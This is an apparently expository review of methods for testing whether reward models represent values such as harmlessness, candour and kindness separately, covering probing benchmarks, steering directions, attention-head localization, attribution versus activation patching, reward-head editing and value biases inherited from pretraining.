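Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, used linear probes to build MRMBench, a benchmark for reward models. It covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and the rest from HelpSteer. For each of these qualities, a probe is trained on about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and then classifies about 1,000 new ones. The easy version has two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a class in between.

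The table gives accuracy on the easy version for a language model with no preference training, the reward model with the highest average, and a small reward model.

| Dimension | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 87.5% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 74.7% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 75.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 72.6% | 72.5% |
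| Complexity | 89.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Average | 75.2% | 80.6% | 74.4% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps reward models capture human preferences, but no model does well on every dimension. On the hard version, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell to 68.9%, and its accuracy on correctness fell to 52.1%.

The last column suggests a more cautious reading. Another small reward model's scores differ from RM-Gemma-2B's by at most 0.2 points on every dimension, most likely because the probes for both models nearly always chose the same class. For complexity, 87% of the training examples are labelled "basic", so a probe can score highly by always choosing that class. If this explanation is right, the best reward model beats such a probe by 33 points on harmlessness but by no more than 3 points on any other dimension. The easy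 version then gives good evidence that the features contain information about harmlessness, but little evidence about the other five dimensions.

MRMBench also shows why probes can't reveal how a reward model uses its features. ArmoRM, which has 19 attribute scores, and FsfairX, which has one overall score, get identical results on all six dimensions of the benchmark's hard version. Shared features would explain this, since ArmoRM's developers built it on another reward model's frozen backbone. The probes replace the models' own heads, so they can't detect differences between those heads.

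To test whether probe accuracy predicts training results, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, using two sizes of backbone. They then trained a language model against each. On every dimension, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often judges preferred the language model's answers on that dimension. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench.

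This supports MRMBench as a general measure of quality, but not as a test of separability. More preference data could improve all six dimensions together, and the reported correlations pair each dimension only with itself.

Huo and colleagues also use the features to explain individual rewards. They group labelled responses into clusters for each dimension and measure how far a new response's features lie from the cluster centres. They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness clusters as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness. But the distance doesn't depend on the reward head's coefficients, so two heads that use the same features in opposite ways would get the same explanation.

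The distances are more useful for spotting unfamiliar responses. When Huo and colleagues excluded responses far from every centre during reinforcement learning, the language model's win rate against its starting version rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Excluding the same number at random instead lowered the win rate to 54.3%.

### Changing one direction in the features

An intervention tests whether a score depends on something by changing it. Researchers first look for a direction that represents a value, often by subtracting one group's average features from another's:

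v = average h of candid answers − average h of evasive answers.

Researchers can then add a multiple of this direction, v, to an answer's features, h, giving h′ = h + αv, or remove the part of h along v, giving h′ = h − (h·v / v·v)v. If a head with coefficients w_k scores the changed features directly, adding αv changes its score by α(w_k·v). If the change is in an earlier layer, researchers have to run the rest of the network to find the effect. In either case, they should measure the change in every value score and repeat the test with random directions to see how much any change of that size affects the scores.

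The direction may combine two values. Suppose the features and heads measure candour and kindness exactly, but the candid answers average 2 for candour and 0 for kindness, while the evasive ones average 0 and 1. The difference between these averages is v = (2, −1). Adding half of v raises the candour score by 1 and lowers the kindness score by 0.5, so the heads appear entangled even though they are separate. Researchers can avoid this by choosing candid and evasive answers that are equally kind.

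### Moral, grammatical and economic value

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) uses two sets of sentences designed to vary one kind of goodness at a time. The first set began with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, each written in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. The second set had 68 sentences that mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch. People's moral ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with their grammatical ratings in the first set, and the same correlation with the objects' prices in the second.

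Cho and colleagues asked more than 20 language models to rate the sentences from −10 to 10. The table shows how the ratings from some of these models correlated with people's ratings and with the logarithm of the actual prices.

| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Price ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with actual prices |
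|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Qwen2.5 7B gave a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children an average of −3.77 for grammar, and a sentence about funding clean water 9.29. Morality influenced the grammar ratings, but not the reverse. All five models' moral ratings correlated at 0.91 or higher with people's, and almost not at all with grammar or price. Larger models were not reliably better, and the confusion between morality and grammar appeared mostly in models with public weights. It also persisted in sentences matched for how predictable they were to the model, so a general tendency to rate unusual text lower is unlikely to explain it.

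The same pattern appeared inside the models. Cho and colleagues found a moral direction by subtracting the average features of 48 harmful actions from those of 48 virtuous ones, and built grammatical and economic directions in a similar way. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. The correlation between the moral and economic directions was 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in layer 17, so a result from one layer may not hold in another.

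For the intervention, they reversed the part of the features that lies along the moral direction:

h′ = h − 2(h·v / v·v)v.

Removing the direction once, without the factor of 2, had not given reliable results. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, which confirms that the direction matters for moral judgement. The reversal also brought the grammar ratings closer to people's. The correlation between the price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 in the best layer. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change in the same way.

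This is good evidence that moral information interfered with the other two judgements, although the size of the effect varied between layers and 0.55 is the best case. But Cho and colleagues studied language models that answered rating questions, not reward models with trained value heads. Developers usually build a reward model's backbone from such a language model, so the results make entanglement in the backbone more plausible. A head trained on suitable labels might still learn a direction that avoids this entanglement.

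Cho and colleagues also found the entanglement in models that had only been pretrained to predict text, so preference training isn't needed to produce it. They suspect the concepts become entangled because people use words such as "good" for deeds, sentences and purchases alike.

### Locating values in attention heads

Researchers can also intervene on a part of the network instead of a direction. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for values in attention heads, the components within each layer of a language model that pass information between words. These are unrelated to the output heads that produce value scores. For each of six qualities, Ma and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head's output and ranked the heads by the probe's accuracy.

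In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of attention heads gave an accuracy above 80% for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness or coherence, but many more did for verbosity and complexity. The researchers then nearly silenced the top 15% of heads for each quality by multiplying part of their computation by a factor such as 0.001. The table shows the share of Llama3.1-8B's answers that a larger language model judged to have the desired quality.

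| Quality | Unchanged model | Random 15% silenced | Top 15% silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 61% | 41% | 14% |
| Helpfulness | 85% | 77% | 34% |
| Coherence | 79% | 69% | 22% |
| Complexity | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| Verbosity | 90% | 92% | 96% |

Silencing a random 15% of heads already lowered honesty by 20 points, so the effect of silencing the selected heads has to be compared with that baseline. The selected heads clearly mattered more than random ones for honesty, helpfulness and coherence, but not for complexity and verbosity, even though many heads predicted these two qualities well. Accurate probes therefore didn't guarantee a causal effect.

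Silencing the attention heads for harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty also affected the other two values, because the three sets of heads overlap substantially. But in most heads shared by harmlessness and honesty, the directions for the two values were roughly at right angles. The directions for harmlessness and helpfulness were more similar.

Adding value directions to the selected heads improved most scores, but steering Qwen3-8B toward all six qualities at once lowered harmlessness from 66% to 60% on one set of prompts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully establish causality. The experiments also used language models, so they show how values can overlap in a backbone but don't test value scores.

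### Attribution and its disagreement with intervention

Attribution breaks a score down into contributions from the network's parts. In common language models, each layer adds two outputs to the features, one from its attention heads and one from a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Because the reward head is linear, we can multiply each output by the head's coefficients w and add up the results:

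r = w·h₀ + Σ(w·attention_l + w·MLP_l) + b.

Here h₀ is the features before the first layer, the sum runs over the layers l, and b is a constant. The contributions add up exactly to the reward, but they don't show what would happen if one part changed, since later layers depend on the outputs of earlier ones.

*reward-lens* compares attribution with activation patching, an intervention that replaces one part's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer. If attribution identified the parts that matter most, both methods would rank them similarly. The paper measures the correlation between the two rankings across all 64 parts of two reward models, a Skywork model and ArmoRM.

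| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed the most, 5.6 points, but replacing the late MLPs' outputs hardly changed the reward. Replacing the first MLP's output changed it by 30 points. Every later layer depends on the first, so this large change doesn't show that the first layer measures helpfulness.

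The evidence is thin, with one pair of answers for each entry in the table. The paper mentions this limit and recommends using attribution to explore a model and patching to support causal claims. The test also concerns overall reward, because the library by default represents ArmoRM by the average of its 19 attribute directions. The results therefore can't show whether attribution works for a particular attribute.

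Another experiment added concept directions to the features. In the Skywork model, the reward rose linearly for all six concepts, including both confidence and hedging, which are near opposites. These two directions may therefore share something else that the model rewards, such as general quality. The slopes were also close to 2.9 times each direction's cosine similarity with the reward head. We would expect this if the added direction reached the linear head almost unchanged, and in that case we could have calculated most of the result from the head's coefficients without the intervention.

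### Editing a reward head

Interventions can also change the head and leave the features alone. BiasReducer, a method by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, makes a reward less dependent on attributes such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. It first trains a detector z for each attribute, using measured differences between answers and rewrites that change the attribute. It then calculates C, the covariance between each feature and z, and edits the reward head's coefficients:

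w′ = w − λ(w·C / C·C)C,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The covariance between the reward and the detector is w·C before the edit and w′·C = (1 − λ)(w·C) afterwards. Setting λ to 0.5 halves it, and setting λ to 1 removes it. The method picks the λ that changes the rewards most without costing too much accuracy on known preferences. For a new dataset, it decides which edits to combine without knowing which answers people preferred.

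Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on pairs where style and human preference conflict, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. A Llama language model trained against an edited reward was less sycophantic (0.03 compared with 0.11 on the judge's scale) and less wordy than one trained against the original, and its quality was almost the same.

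The choice of direction made a large difference. The autoencoder that supplies the detectors also learns a direction for each attribute, which it uses to reconstruct the features. Editing along these directions instead of C improved accuracy by less than one point on each benchmark. So a direction a model learns for an attribute isn't necessarily the one to remove from the reward.

In a model with several value heads, editing the kindness head would not change the candour score, but changing the shared features could affect both scores. The edit works by reducing a correlation, so it is better suited to length than to candour, as a correlation penalty is. Liu and colleagues tested only models with one overall reward, and none of the attributes they edited was a value the reward was meant to measure.

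### Values inherited from the base model

Earlier training on text gives a backbone associations before it is trained on any value labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma language models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible one-word answers by reward. They compared words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

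Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

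Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings to rule out differences in preference data. When they used 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, and found that mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 or more. A model based on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons. Two models from other researchers showed a clear gap after more than 630,000, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the language model's abilities.

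These are relative differences between models on very short answers, so they don't show which model is closer to people's values. Christian and colleagues also tested overall rewards, not value heads. Still, much of the gap remained after training on tens of thousands of comparisons, so a kindness head trained on a few thousand labels might have a similar problem. Labels for kindness might correct a kindness score faster than overall preferences would, but this experiment didn't test that.

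When a linear head is trained on a frozen backbone, the base model can influence how the head scores answers that the labels don't cover. Suppose the backbone has 4,096 features and the head learns from 500 comparisons on kindness. Each comparison changes the head's coefficients along the difference between the two answers' features. If the coefficients start at zero, they remain a weighted sum of these 500 differences, so at least 3,596 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the score. A new answer's score depends on how closely its features resemble those differences, and the base model determines that resemblance.

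If most of the labelled answers show kindness through comforting words, the labels don't determine how kind it is to tell a patient, "You can decide which treatment to try first." One base model may place this sentence close to the comforting answers and another may place it far away, so heads trained on the two models could agree on every labelled pair and still score the sentence very differently. Developers can look for such cases by training the same head on two base models and comparing the scores on new answers. More labels would be especially useful where the scores differ, but agreement doesn't rule out a bias that both base models share.

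### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The features contain information that predicts the value's labels | Whether any score uses this information, and whether it concerns the value or something that accompanies it |
| Attribution | How the parts of the network add up to a score for a given answer | How the score would change if one part changed |
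| Intervention on the features | Which scores change when a direction or part changes | Whether the change affects only the named value, and whether real answers ever produce such features |
| Editing a head | How a score behaves when it depends less on one direction | Whether the edit removed a bias or part of the value itself |

Intervention comes closest to testing whether a reward model represents values separately, because it can show whether changing candour in the features also changes the kindness score. None of these experiments changed one value's direction in a reward model and then measured every value score. ArmoRM would be a natural model to try this on, since *reward-lens* can already extract a separate direction for each of ArmoRM's 19 attributes and flag changed features that don't resemble those of real answers.
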